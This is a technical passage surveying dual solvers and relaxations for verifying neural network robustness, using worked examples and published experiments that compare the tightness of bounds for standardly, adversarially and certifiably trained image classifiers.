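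Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, proposed a different dual. They give each hidden neuron's input two copies, one computed by the affine layer and one received by the ReLU, and put a price only on disagreement between the copies. Substituting the affine layer's formula for the first copy gives

q(ρ) = min [ w·v_K + b + Σ ρ_k·(z_k − W_k v_{k−1} − b_k) ],

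where each pair (z_k, v_k) must lie in its neuron's triangle. The first sum in d is still there, but the second has gone, because the minimisation itself now enforces the link between a ReLU's input and output.

This minimum is cheap to compute because it splits into one small problem per neuron and one for the image. Let c be the total coefficient of an unstable neuron's output v in the objective. A linear function on a triangle has its minimum at a corner, so the neuron contributes the smallest of three numbers:

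ρl at the corner (l, 0), 0 at the corner (0, 0), and (ρ + c)u at the corner (u, u).

The subproblem for the image is to minimise a linear function over the ball, and it has a closed-form solution for both norms. The whole computation takes roughly one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a GPU can run it for many neurons and images at once.

The one-input network from the earlier sections has margin 0.2 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x). It has two multipliers, ρ₁ for the ReLU input 2x and ρ₂ for the ReLU input x. At ε = 0.6, 2x ranges over [−0.8, 1.6] and x over [−0.4, 0.8]. The bound is 0.2 plus the three contributions in the table.

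| ρ₁ | ρ₂ | ReLU(2x) | ReLU(x) | Image | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| −1 | ⅔ | 0 | −0.267 | −0.533 | −0.6 |
| −0.6 | ⅔ | 0 | −0.267 | −0.213 | −0.28 |
| −⅓ | ⅔ | 0 | −0.267 | 0 | −0.067 |

The first row is the IBP bound and the second is CROWN's. This follows from De Palma and colleagues' proof that every bound from a linear propagation method such as CROWN corresponds to some setting of the multipliers, and that setting them all to zero gives IBP. A dual solver can therefore start from CROWN's bound. The last row is the optimum of the triangle relaxation, which no setting of the multipliers can exceed.

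To improve a multiplier, the solver uses the difference between the two copies at the current minimum. In the CROWN row, the minimum for ReLU(2x) is at an input of 0, while the image's minimum is at x = −0.4, which makes the affine layer's copy −0.8. The difference, 0.8, is a supergradient, the counterpart of a gradient for a concave function with kinks. The solver multiplies it by a step size and adds the result to ρ₁.

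A poor step size can make the solver appear to converge well below the optimum. Suppose ρ₂ stays at ⅔ and the step size is 0.5. Then ρ₁ goes from −1 to −0.6 and then to −0.2, which is past the optimum. There the image's minimum jumps to x = 0.8, the supergradient becomes −1.6, and the next step returns ρ₁ to −1. The bounds keep repeating −0.6, −0.28, −0.28, so the best bound stays 0.213 below the relaxation's optimum. A step size of 0.01 avoids the cycle but moves ρ₁ by only 0.008 per iteration, so reaching the optimum takes 84 iterations. Solvers usually start with larger steps and shrink them.

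### Why one dual converges faster than the other

Both duals have the same optimum, which is also the optimum of the triangle LP, so with unlimited iterations the choice between them would not matter. De Palma and colleagues proved that they differ before that point. For any multipliers μ and λ,

q(μ) ≥ d(μ, λ).

The decomposition is therefore at least as tight for any λ, provided the two use the same μ. Bunel and colleagues had already proved this inequality. The later paper adds the condition for equality, which is λ_k = W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1} in every hidden layer except the last, where λ_K = −w.

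The proof uses the fact that the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the separate minimums. In d, a neuron's input z and output v appear in separate problems, so each can take the value that lowers the bound most, whereas in q the pair has to stay in the triangle. When λ satisfies the equality condition, v drops out of the objective in d, so choosing it separately doesn't lower the bound.

In the one-input network, the best values are λ₁ = −1 and λ₂ = 1. Suppose a solver has found the best μ (μ₁ = −⅓, μ₂ = ⅔) but still has λ₂ = 0.5. The minimisation can then set the input of ReLU(x) to −0.4 and its output to 0.8, although the true output for that input is 0. The bound from d is −0.467, whereas q gives the optimum, −0.067, at the same μ.

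The older dual has two multipliers, λ and μ, for each hidden neuron, while the decomposition has one. In a deep network, the best λ in one layer also depends on μ in the next, so a solver for the older dual has to correct λ every time μ changes. The decomposition searches only settings where λ already has its best value for the current μ, and these always include an optimum. De Palma and colleagues note that Salman and colleagues had written down the same restriction without studying its effect on iterative solvers.

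Bunel and colleagues developed a second solver for the decomposition, the proximal solver, which adds a penalty on the squared disagreement between the copies. The penalty makes the inner problem smooth enough for the solver to calculate the best step for each layer exactly. The user still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and each iteration takes longer.

### The 1,040-iteration result

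The main evidence that solvers can stay far from the optimum for a long time comes from De Palma and colleagues. They tested the solvers on CIFAR-10 images with a network called "Wide", which has 6,244 ReLUs, two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. The network was adversarially trained with a 50-step PGD attack at a radius of 8/255, and the verification radius was 12/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. For each image and each of the nine wrong classes, they measured each solver's running time and the distance between its bound and the optimum of the triangle LP, which they computed exactly with the commercial solver Gurobi.

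All the iterative solvers started from CROWN's bound and used the same intermediate bounds. For each layer, these were the tighter of the bounds from CROWN and from Wong and Kolter's method, which also uses linear propagation but draws its lower line parallel to the chord. De Palma and colleagues set each solver's number of iterations so that all the solvers took the same average time, and ran the comparison with three time budgets.

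On the adversarially trained network, a few iterations removed the loosest of CROWN's bounds, and running more iterations clearly improved the average bound. The decomposition with supergradient steps gave consistently tighter bounds than the older dual, and the proximal solver's bounds were tighter still on average. De Palma and colleagues also ran the older solver and evaluated q at its final μ. This tightened the bounds, as the inequality implies, but optimising q from the start worked better. Stopping Gurobi early made its bounds much worse without saving much time. The dual solvers improved on CROWN's bounds but took about a thousand times as long.

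An appendix repeats the experiment on a standardly trained network at a verification radius of 5/255. The advantage of the decomposition was even larger there, and some of the older solver's bounds were still "rather loose" after 1,040 iterations. In the authors' later branch-and-bound tests, 260 iterations of the older solver took about as long as 100 of the proximal solver. At that ratio, 1,040 iterations would take about as long as 400 proximal ones.

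Bunel and colleagues reported the same result a year earlier, using looser intermediate bounds from IBP and Wong and Kolter's method, and without starting from CROWN. The slow convergence therefore occurred with both sets of intermediate bounds.

The experiment cannot show whether standard training makes the dual problem harder to solve, because the two networks were verified only at different radii, a factor of 2.4 apart. De Palma and colleagues chose the smaller radius for the standardly trained network because it had no defence against attacks. A smaller radius usually means fewer unstable ReLUs and narrower triangles, which should make the problem easier, so that network's slow convergence is if anything more surprising.

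The distances in this experiment are also distances to the LP optimum, so they measure only the optimisation gap, not how close the bounds are to the true margin.

The experiment is also limited because it bounds the margin from above, whereas a certificate of robustness needs a positive lower bound. A negative upper bound for some wrong class proves that the network is vulnerable. Both kinds of bound use the same triangles, so the experiment is a fair comparison of solvers. But the triangles loosen an upper bound through neurons that enter the margin with a positive sign, and a lower bound through those with a negative sign, so the gaps may differ in size between the two.

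Step sizes are another complication. De Palma and colleagues tuned them on a small subset of the CIFAR-10 test images and decreased them linearly from 0.01 to 0.0001 for both supergradient solvers. They report that these settings worked best for both in the main experiment, but they mention no separate tuning in the appendix on the standardly trained network.

A step size and iteration count that suit one network can be much too small for another. If the output of the one-input network were ten times larger, CROWN's value for ρ₁ would be −10 and the best value −3.33, but the supergradient would still be 0.8. At a step size of 0.01, the solver would then need 834 iterations instead of 84. Adam, the update rule that De Palma and colleagues used, rescales the steps, but this doesn't solve the problem because it usually limits each move to about the step size. Under their schedule, a multiplier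 can move a total of about 5 in 1,040 iterations. If standard training produces larger logits or a steeper margin, the best multipliers may be further from their starting values.

That explanation and the broader claim that the older dual scales poorly on standardly trained networks are both hypotheses. Neither paper tests the explanation by tuning the steps on each network or by rescaling the logits. The results show that the loose bounds were not due to the network alone, because the decomposition gave tighter bounds on the same network in the same time.

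The remaining optimisation gap may also matter less than it seems. De Palma and colleagues tried several solvers inside a branch-and-bound verifier on another network with the Wide architecture, trained with a certified training method. The verifier took 1,237 seconds on average with exact LP solutions from Gurobi, and timed out on 17% of problems under a one-hour limit. It took 499 seconds on average with the proximal solver, which stops short of the optimum, and timed out on 10%. Bounds from propagation methods alone were too loose, and the verifier timed out on 84% of problems. Part of the difference comes from hardware, because Gurobi ran on six processor cores and the others on a graphics card. For this verifier, bounds close to the optimum were more useful than exact ones because they left more time for branching.

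### An adversarially trained network where the relaxation was the main cause

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham et al., 2020) measured both gaps on the same network. Its solver works on the dual of an SDP relaxation, and its slow convergence would differ in form from that of the LP solvers.

Along with the ReLU condition v(v − z) = 0 and its two inequalities, the relaxation has a quadratic condition that keeps each neuron within its intermediate bounds. Moving all of these into the objective with multipliers λ gives a quadratic function of the neuron values. After scaling every neuron to the range [−1, 1], the solver collects the linear and quadratic coefficients in a matrix M(λ). It also uses one extra non-negative multiplier κ_i for each of the N neurons and one for the constant. In the convention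 used here, the certified bound on the margin is

−c(λ) − ½ Σ κ_i − ½(N + 1)δ,

where c(λ) is the constant term and δ is the amount by which the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ) falls below zero. If the eigenvalue is not negative, δ is zero. As with the LP duals, every allowed choice of multipliers gives a valid bound.

Because of the last term, a small optimisation error can loosen the bound substantially in a big network. With 10,000 neurons, an eigenvalue of −0.0001 lowers the bound by half a logit. During optimisation, the solver also approximates the eigenvalue with the Lanczos method, which takes about 0.1 seconds on one of the convolutional networks, compared with five minutes for an exact computation. Only the final certificate uses the exact value. On a network trained with an equal mix of standard and adversarial loss, the exact and approximate bounds differed by 0.14 logits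 on average, while the total gap between the certified bound and the PGD margin averaged 0.60 logits.

To separate the two gaps, Dathathri and colleagues used an adversarially trained MNIST network with three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. This network is small enough for an interior-point solver, which finds the optimum of the SDP almost exactly but needs too much memory for large networks. They ran this solver, their own iterative solver and PGD on ten random images. For each image, they used the wrong class whose score PGD had brought closest to the correct class's score.

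The SDP optimum was on average 0.80 logits from the PGD margin (standard deviation 0.22). The iterative solver, which was limited to 15,000 iterations for such networks, gave a bound that was on average another 0.10 logits from the optimum (standard deviation 0.07). Running the solver to convergence would have removed only about a ninth of the total distance between the PGD margin and the solver's bound.

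The 0.80 includes any shortfall of the PGD attack, so it is an upper limit on the average relaxation gap. The optimisation gap could be the larger of the two only if PGD missed most of the true worst case, which seems unlikely on a network this small but isn't impossible. Ten images is also a small sample. However, the ratio between the two gaps is easier to interpret than either gap alone, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

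Early in the work on this network, the gradients for the multipliers of the quadratic ReLU conditions were around 1,000, although the multipliers' final values were around 0.01. Dathathri and colleagues cut the step size for these multipliers by a factor of ten, which made the optimisation much more stable. The convolutional networks did not need this change. So an adversarially trained network can also need its own step sizes, and a comparison that uses the same settings for every network may partly reflect how well those settings suit each network.

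Dathathri and colleagues could not make the same split for their larger networks, because the interior-point solver would need roughly 10 petabytes of memory for 10,000 neurons. They found that the gap between the certificate and PGD grows with network size, and they leave open whether a better relaxation or a better solver would help more.

### The effect of intermediate bounds

Most of the looseness on the small MNIST network came from the intermediate bounds. The main runs computed these with interval arithmetic, to match the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues. When Dathathri and colleagues used CROWN instead, verified accuracy rose from 83.0% to 91.2%. PGD accuracy was 93.4%, so the change closed 8.2 of the 10.4 percentage points between verified and PGD accuracy.

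This relaxation uses the intermediate bounds l and u in the condition (v − l)(v − u) ≤ 0, which keeps v between l and u. The relaxation represents v as a vector, and the condition limits that vector's length. A wider interval allows a longer vector, which can make a larger angle with the fixed vector e.

The triangle relaxation has the same weakness. In the one-input network at ε = 0.6, the input of ReLU(x) ranges over [−0.4, 0.8]. Suppose an imprecise method returned [−0.8, 1.6], which is valid but twice as wide. The triangle's greatest error would double from 0.267 to 0.533, and the best possible bound would drop from −0.067 to −0.333. A solver that converged fully would stop at −0.333, and its progress wouldn't show that the wide interval had caused the looser bound.

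Computing every intermediate bound as tightly as possible can take more time than it saves. De Palma and colleagues compared three strategies inside branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks from certified training, with 100 problems per network. In the table, "WK" stands for Wong and Kolter's method. Each cell gives the average time and the average number of subproblems, counting timed-out problems as one hour.

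| Intermediate bounds | Base (3,172 ReLUs) | Wide (6,244 ReLUs) | Deep (6,756 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of IBP and WK, updated after each split | 527 s; 94,959 | 246 s; 21,429 | 31 s; 1,704 |
| Best of CROWN and WK, updated after each split | 385 s; 56,824 | 248 s; 15,750 | 18 s; 490 |
| Best of CROWN and WK, computed once at the start | 329 s; 97,219 | 230 s; 43,953 | 11 s; 534 |

Replacing IBP with CROWN reduced the number of subproblems on all three networks, by more than two thirds on the deepest one, but on the Wide network the extra computation offset the time saved. The fastest strategy on every network was to compute the tighter bounds once and never update them, even though this meant more branching. A verifier that doesn't branch cannot compensate for loose intermediate bounds this way, so tightening them is more worthwhile.

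These networks come from certified training, and the semidefinite result comes from a single adversarially trained network. Neither experiment shows whether better intermediate bounds help standardly trained networks more or less than the networks tested.

### Changing the relaxation instead of running longer

When a solver is already close to the optimum of the triangle relaxation, extra time is better spent on a tighter relaxation. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) write that earlier dual solvers get very close to that optimum in a fraction of the time an off-the-shelf solver needs. The loose bounds after 1,040 iterations are an exception. The paper then develops dual solvers for a tighter relaxation, which treats a neuron's output as a function of all the values that feed into it.

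For the margin 1.2 − max(x₁, x₂), further iterations cannot raise the triangle's best bound above −0.3. With v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the tighter relaxation adds the inequality v ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives

1.2 − x₂ − v ≥ 1.2 − x₂ − (1 − x₂) = 0.2,

which is the true minimum.

The dual is hard to solve for a real network because each inequality needs its own multiplier, and a neuron with 100 inputs can have more than 10³⁰ inequalities. The two solvers in *Scaling the Convex Barrier* use different methods to avoid storing all the multipliers.

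The first, Active Set, starts with the multipliers of the triangle relaxation. After a fixed number of iterations, it finds the inequality that the current solution violates most for each neuron and adds a multiplier for it. The solver adds multipliers before the current problem converges because, even at convergence, the solution it tests would not generally be optimal for the relaxation. Each added multiplier uses more memory, which in practice limits how tight the bound can get.

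The second solver, Saddle Point, uses all the inequalities but stores only a few sums over their multipliers. This works because each update changes very few multipliers. The solver also needs an upper limit on the size of the multipliers. If the limit is too low, it excludes the best multipliers, and the solver converges to a bound below the relaxation's optimum, leaving an optimisation gap even after full convergence. The paper sets the limits by a rule of thumb, though it notes that a search could find limits large enough to include the optimum.

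A tighter relaxation also needs the ordinary intermediate bounds, which limit each neuron's input. The original version of this relaxation did not explicitly include these limits, and the paper gives an example where omitting them makes the bound looser than the triangle relaxation's. The paper reports that, with the limits included, Active Set gives much tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation when more computing time is available.

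In branch and bound, a verifier can use its time to split the problem further instead of running more solver iterations. De Palma and colleagues observe that the gain from each iteration shrinks near the optimum, and the gain from each split shrinks deeper in the search. Their verifier therefore estimates both gains as it runs, and runs more solver iterations only when the expected improvement, adjusted for the extra time, exceeds that of recent splits. This reduced the average time on the Wide network from 230 to 166 seconds.

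### How to tell the two causes apart

The most reliable way to tell whether a loose bound comes from the solver or the relaxation is to solve the relaxation exactly on a small sample of images, keeping the intermediate bounds fixed. The difference between the iterative solver's bound and this optimum is the optimisation gap, and the difference between the optimum and the PGD margin is an upper bound on the relaxation gap. Gurobi can solve the triangle LP exactly for networks of several thousand neurons, but an interior-point solver can solve SDP relaxations only for much smaller networks.

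When solving the relaxation exactly takes too long, any set of neuron values that satisfies all its constraints gives an upper limit on its optimum, namely the margin at those values, and the dual bound gives a lower limit. In the one-input network at ε = 0.6, setting x to 0, the output of ReLU(2x) to 0 and the output of ReLU(x) to 0.267 satisfies every constraint and gives a margin of −0.067. If the solver's bound is −0.08, at most 0.013 of its looseness can come from the optimisation. Whatever the solver's bound, the negative margin shows that the relaxation cannot certify the network, so the user can stop the solver.

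The values that attain the minimum in the dual function usually don't give an upper bound on the relaxation's optimum, because the copies of each neuron's input still disagree. One can instead take the image from that solution and compute the layers in order, giving each ReLU either its true output or the value on the chord, whichever lowers the margin more. The resulting point is feasible only if every value stays within its intermediate bounds. A PGD image also satisfies the constraints, but its margin is often too far above the optimum to be a useful bound.

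A bound that levels off is weak evidence that the solver has reached the best bound the relaxation allows. The one-input solver with a step size of 0.5 never gets above −0.28, although the relaxation allows −0.067. Restarting with smaller steps, or with the other dual, would reveal this gap. If several solvers with separately tuned steps stop at the same value, the relaxation is the more likely cause of the loose bound, and the next thing to try is tighter intermediate bounds.

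Testing whether training affects the solver, the relaxation or both would require training the same architecture standardly and adversarially, verifying both networks at the same radius and tuning the steps for each. The LP experiments include both kinds of network but use different radii and report only the optimisation gap. The semidefinite experiment reports both the optimisation and relaxation gaps, but only for an adversarially trained network.

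## The same architectures trained differently: linear relaxations

A 2019 experiment by Salman and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled test of how training affects tightness. They compared standard, adversarial and certified training on the same architectures and solved the triangle LP exactly, so their results contain no optimisation gap.

### How the comparison worked

All but one of the networks were trained with the same published code. For certified training, that code uses bounds from Wong and Kolter's method.

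Salman and colleagues then verified the networks with three methods. The greedy verifier uses Wong and Kolter's method for every bound. The hybrid verifier keeps the greedy intermediate bounds but solves the LP for the output exactly. The full LP verifier also computes every intermediate bound by LP. By the barrier theorem, no method that relaxes ReLUs one at a time can give a tighter bound than the full LP.

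Solving the LPs took around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, or more than 22 years of processor time. The LPs took longer to solve for robustly trained networks than for standardly trained or untrained ones, possibly because the code did not simplify stable neurons. Mixed-integer verifiers, by contrast, are much faster on networks from certified training, so solving time is a poor guide to how tight the LP bound is.

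### Error rates at the same radius

The equal-radius comparison uses an MNIST network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs. In the table, PGD error is the share of test images the network misclassifies with or without an attack, and LP error is the share that the full LP cannot certify. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Training | Radius ε | PGD error | LP error | Gap (points) | Share of images surviving PGD that the LP leaves uncertified |
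|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 10.06% | 26.41% | 16.4 | 18% |
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.37% | 65.70% | 45.3 | 57% |
| Standard | 0.05 | 53.37% | 97.95% | 44.6 | 96% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 10.04% | 5.9 | 6% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.06% | 23.29% | 17.2 | 18% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 61.59% | 45.7 | 54% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 17.24% | 3.9 | 4% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 33.85% | 37.50% | 3.7 | 6% |
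| Certified | 0.3 | 57.29% | 60.17% | 2.9 | 7% |

At ε = 0.03, the gap is nearly eight times as wide after standard training as after adversarial training. At ε = 0.05, it is only 2.6 times as wide, but the standardly trained network's gap could hardly be wider, because PGD already defeats the network on 53% of images and the LP certifies only 2% of the test set.

The advantage of adversarial training disappears at larger radii. At ε = 0.1 the gap is 45.7 points, about the same as the standardly trained network's at 0.03. In the last column, the LP leaves 18% of the surviving images uncertified for the standardly trained network at 0.02 and the adversarially trained one at 0.05. It leaves a little over half uncertified at 0.03 and 0.1, respectively. On this architecture, then, adversarial training shifted the looseness to radii about 2.5 to 3.3 times larger rather than removing it.

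Smaller weights could produce such a shift, since they affect the relaxation much as a smaller radius does. The error rates alone aren't enough to confirm this; we would also need to know how many ReLUs are unstable in each network and how wide their intervals are.

Robustness to PGD shifted by at least as much. At ε = 0.1, the adversarially trained network has a PGD error of 15.9% and a gap of 45.7 points. The standardly trained network doesn't reach a gap of that size until its PGD error is 20.4%. So adversarial training gives no advantage in tightness when the networks are matched by PGD error instead of radius. Certified training does give an advantage, because at ε = 0.1 its PGD error is close to that of adversarial training but its gap is about a twelfth as wide. It loses little ordinary accuracy at that radius, misclassifying 4.1% of unperturbed images compared with 3.3% for adversarial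 training, but at ε = 0.3 it misclassifies 39%.

Some of the images in each gap may be vulnerable ones that PGD failed to break. The mixed-integer verifier settled many of them. At ε = 0.03, its results limit the relaxation's share of the gap to between 4.3 and 5.9 points for adversarial training, and between 17.0 and 45.3 points for standard training. The adversarially trained network therefore loses fewer certificates to the relaxation, regardless of how the undecided images turn out. At ε = 0.05, it probably still loses fewer, but the ranges overlap (11.9 to 17.2 points for adversarial training, 3.9 to 44.6 for standard training). The verifier decided every image for the networks from certified training. The relaxation accounts for 2.8 of the 3.9 points in their gap at ε = 0.1 but only 0.3 of the 2.9 points at ε = 0.3, and the rest are vulnerable images that PGD failed to break.

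Solving the LP exactly helped the standardly and adversarially trained networks about equally where their gaps were similar. It closed about 18% of the gap between the greedy verifier and PGD for standard training at a radius of 0.03 and for adversarial training at 0.1. At the smaller radii, it closed about 35% for both, except in the saturated case at 0.05.

The main weakness is that Salman and colleagues tested each adversarially trained network only at the radius it was trained at, so the three adversarial rows describe three different networks, while the three standard rows all describe the same one. A network trained at 0.1 and tested at 0.03 might have a gap different from 5.9 points. The growth of the gap from 5.9 to 45.7 points could therefore come partly from the larger training radius, not just the larger verification radius. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so sampling error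 in each gap is only about half a point. But there is only one network per setting, so the results don't show how much the gap varies between training runs.

### Certified and attacked radii

A second experiment covered more architectures but only ten images from each dataset. Salman and colleagues compared each image's attacked radius with its certified radius, as in the CNN-WIDE-4 example from the first section. Adversarial and certified training both used a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the attacked radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for standard and adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for certified training. On CIFAR-10, they reported that it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all three kinds of training.

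The table gives the median percentage gap between the two radii with the full LP. CNN-SMALL has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. The number in CNN-WIDE scales layer width, and the number in CNN-DEEP scales the number of convolutional layers. MLP stands for a fully connected network, and the numbers after it give the number of hidden layers and their width. A dash means there is no result.

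| Dataset and network | Untrained | Standard | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-SMALL | 49% | 61% | 44% | 26% |
| MNIST, CNN-WIDE-1 | 62% | 53% | 38% | 31% |
| MNIST, CNN-WIDE-2 | 68% | 60% | 42% | 21% |
| MNIST, CNN-WIDE-4 | 75% | 63% | 55% | 29% |
| MNIST, CNN-WIDE-8 | – | 69% | 56% | – |
| MNIST, CNN-DEEP-1 | 69% | 55% | 36% | 18% |
| MNIST, CNN-DEEP-2 | – | 79% | 36% | – |
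| MNIST, MLP 2 × 100 | 58% | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| MNIST, MLP 9 × 100 | – | 57% | 64% | 26% |
| MNIST, MLP 9 × 500 | – | 63% | 79% | – |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-SMALL | 57% | 44% | 25% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-WIDE-1 | 41% | 39% | 42% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-WIDE-2 | 46% | 52% | 26% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-WIDE-4 | 68% | 33% | 43% | 40% |

On MNIST, adversarial training narrows the percentage gap between the certified and attacked radii for all the convolutional networks and the shallow MLP, but not for the two MLPs with nine hidden layers. The gap narrows only if the certified radius grows by a larger factor than the attacked radius. For CNN-SMALL, adversarial training multiplied the mean attacked radius by 2.9 and the mean certified radius by 4.6. For the 9 × 500 network, the factors were 2.8 and 1.7. Resistance to attack improved by about the same factor in both networks, but the LP could certify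 much less of the improvement in the deep one.

The 2 × 100 network has the same architecture as the one in the error-rate table. Its median gap falls from 46% to 33% with adversarial training, but the ratio of its mean radii rises slightly, from 1.78 to 1.86. The two measures also differ on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training gives tighter bounds on two of the four architectures by median gap and on all four by the ratio of mean radii. The CIFAR-10 results cover only ten images, too few to support a ranking.

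More surprisingly, certified training shows no clear advantage on CIFAR-10. This is probably because the search tests these networks far beyond their training radius of about 0.031. Their mean certified radii range from 0.049 to 0.087, and their mean attacked radii from 0.104 to 0.157. Certified training tightens the bound at the training radius, but nothing in its objective keeps the bound tight at several times that radius.

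The untrained networks, which have random weights, have a wider median gap than the standardly trained ones on eight of the ten architectures with both results. Standard training therefore doesn't seem to be what makes LP bounds loose.

For CNN-SMALL on MNIST, exact intermediate bounds added at least about twice as much to the mean certified radius as an exact solution for the output. With standard training, the radius rises from 0.0150 with the greedy verifier to 0.0163 with the hybrid and 0.0189 with the full LP, while PGD succeeds at 0.0527. After adversarial training, the corresponding radii are 0.0734, 0.0771 and 0.0859, with PGD at 0.1552. The searches with the two LP verifiers stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the greedy radius, so the smaller increases are imprecise, but the gap to PGD is much larger than this tolerance in both cases.

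### Single-neuron relaxations beyond the triangle

Later linear methods had to use more information to beat the full LP. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on their tighter relaxation of a single neuron.

The faster one, FastC2V, first computes CROWN's bound with a backward pass. It then works forward to find the neuron values that attain this bound in the relaxed problem. At each unstable neuron, it looks for the inequality of the tighter relaxation that these values violate most, and uses it in place of the chord. A second backward pass gives a new bound, and the verifier keeps the better of the two. In a small example in the paper, an output has a true maximum of 3. CROWN's lines give an upper bound of 4, and the replacement gives 3.83. The slower verifier, OptC2V, solves the triangle LP, adds the most violated inequality for every neuron, and solves again, for three rounds.

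Both verifiers ran on seven existing networks. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each verifier certified. The last column gives the number of images that the network classified correctly and a gradient attack failed to break. For the LP column, the verifier solves an LP for every intermediate bound, much like the full LP of Salman and colleagues. Names such as "6 × 100" describe fully connected networks.

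| Network | Training | Radius ε | LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | Standard | 0.026 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | Standard | 0.026 | 223 | 269 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | Standard | 0.015 | 344 | 477 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | Standard | 0.015 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | Standard | 0.12 | 242 | 274 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
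| MNIST, ConvBig | Certified (DiffAI) | 0.3 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

On the five standardly trained networks, the triangle LP certified 24% to 38% of the images that withstood the attack, and OptC2V certified 47% to 67%. OptC2V raised the share from 77% to 83% on the adversarially trained network and from 89% to 93% on the network from certified training. It closed roughly a quarter to a half of the gap between the LP and the attack on the standardly trained networks, and a little under a quarter on the adversarially trained one. OptC2V took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the LP.

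FastC2V certified more images than the full LP on six of the seven networks, in much less time. Adding one well-chosen inequality per neuron often helped more than solving the weaker relaxation exactly.

The kPoly column gives earlier results from a multi-neuron method, which certified fewer images than OptC2V on five networks and slightly more on the other two. On the adversarially trained network, the two methods certified almost the same number, 398 and 399 of 482 images, although they tighten the triangle relaxation in different ways. The remaining images could be robust ones that both relaxations are too loose to certify, or vulnerable ones that the attack missed.

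These figures can't show whether adversarial training makes a network easier to bound, because the only adversarially trained network is also the only one on CIFAR-10, and its test radius is about half of the smallest on MNIST. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues repeated the MNIST tests on 16 networks with different random starting weights for each of three architectures. Both verifiers again did well across a range of radii, but all of those networks had standard training.

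### Multi-neuron bounds in 2026

Multi-neuron bounds can take so long to compute that a verifier runs out of time to use them. As a compromise, Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute such bounds for only two or three neurons at a time and use single-neuron bounds for the rest. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from the one that branch and bound uses to pick which neuron to split.

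The method then bounds weighted sums of the chosen neurons' relaxation errors, with weights of −1, 0 or 1. It uses only sums with at least two nonzero weights, so d neurons give 3^d − 2d − 1 sums, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To sharpen a bound, the method computes it separately for every on/off pattern of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest result, which is valid for all the patterns. Finally, it adds the new inequalities to an LP that tightens the intervals throughout the network.

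Shmuel and Katz used partial multi-neuron bounds to replace the first round of bound computation in Marabou, a complete verifier. They ran 272 robustness queries on MNIST networks with piecewise linear activations, mostly leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs instead of being flat. Within the time limit of just under four hours, Marabou solved 245 queries with partial multi-neuron bounds, 174 with single-neuron bounds alone, and only 40 with multi-neuron bounds for nearly every unstable neuron. On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, it solved 98 of 100 queries with the partial bounds and 33 with single-neuron bounds.

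Tighter bounds therefore helped only when they could be computed quickly enough to leave time for the search. The counts of solved queries don't measure tightness directly, since a solved query may end in a proof of robustness or in a counterexample, and there is no PGD result for comparison. They also show little about the effect of training. Shmuel and Katz trained two of the four networks, took the other two from an existing benchmark, and mention no adversarial training in their account of the experiments.

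In 2026, Chiu and colleagues retested Salman and colleagues' MNIST CNN-SMALL networks, both standardly and adversarially trained, this time with ℓ2 perturbations. The standardly trained network withstood PGD on 98% of images at a radius of 0.15, and the adversarially trained network on 98.5% at 0.25. α-CROWN certified 3% of images for the standardly trained network and none for the adversarially trained one. BICCOS, a stronger linear verifier that adds branching and cutting planes (extra inequalities), certified 30.5% and 3.5%, respectively, with a limit of 150 seconds per image.

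Here the adversarially trained network has the wider gap, but its test radius is two thirds larger, so the comparison again cannot separate the effect of training from that of the radius. The result does show that a network can withstand PGD on nearly every image while linear methods certify almost none, even after adversarial training and seven more years of work on the verifiers. The semidefinite-based method in the same paper certified far more images on both networks, so the linear verifiers, rather than weakness in the networks, caused most of the missing certificates.

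## The same architectures trained differently: semidefinite relaxations and complete verifiers

On some robust networks, the linear relaxations certify almost no images, so they are poorly suited to comparing training methods. Semidefinite relaxations and complete verifiers certify many more, and some of the tests used networks that Salman and colleagues had already trained and verified with LPs. At a fixed radius, adversarial training makes these networks much easier to certify. When the networks are matched by their robustness to PGD, whether adversarial training still helps depends on the norm and the verifier.

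### What the semidefinite relaxation keeps and the triangle loses

The SDP relaxation's condition v(v − z) = 0 on a ReLU's input z and output v multiplies unknowns together, which a linear program can't handle. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore stack the number 1, the pixel values and the neuron outputs into one vector s and form the matrix P = s sᵀ. P has an entry for every product of two values, and its first row holds the values themselves, each multiplied by 1. Every condition is now linear in the entries of P, including the pixel interval l ≤ x ≤ u, rewritten as x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

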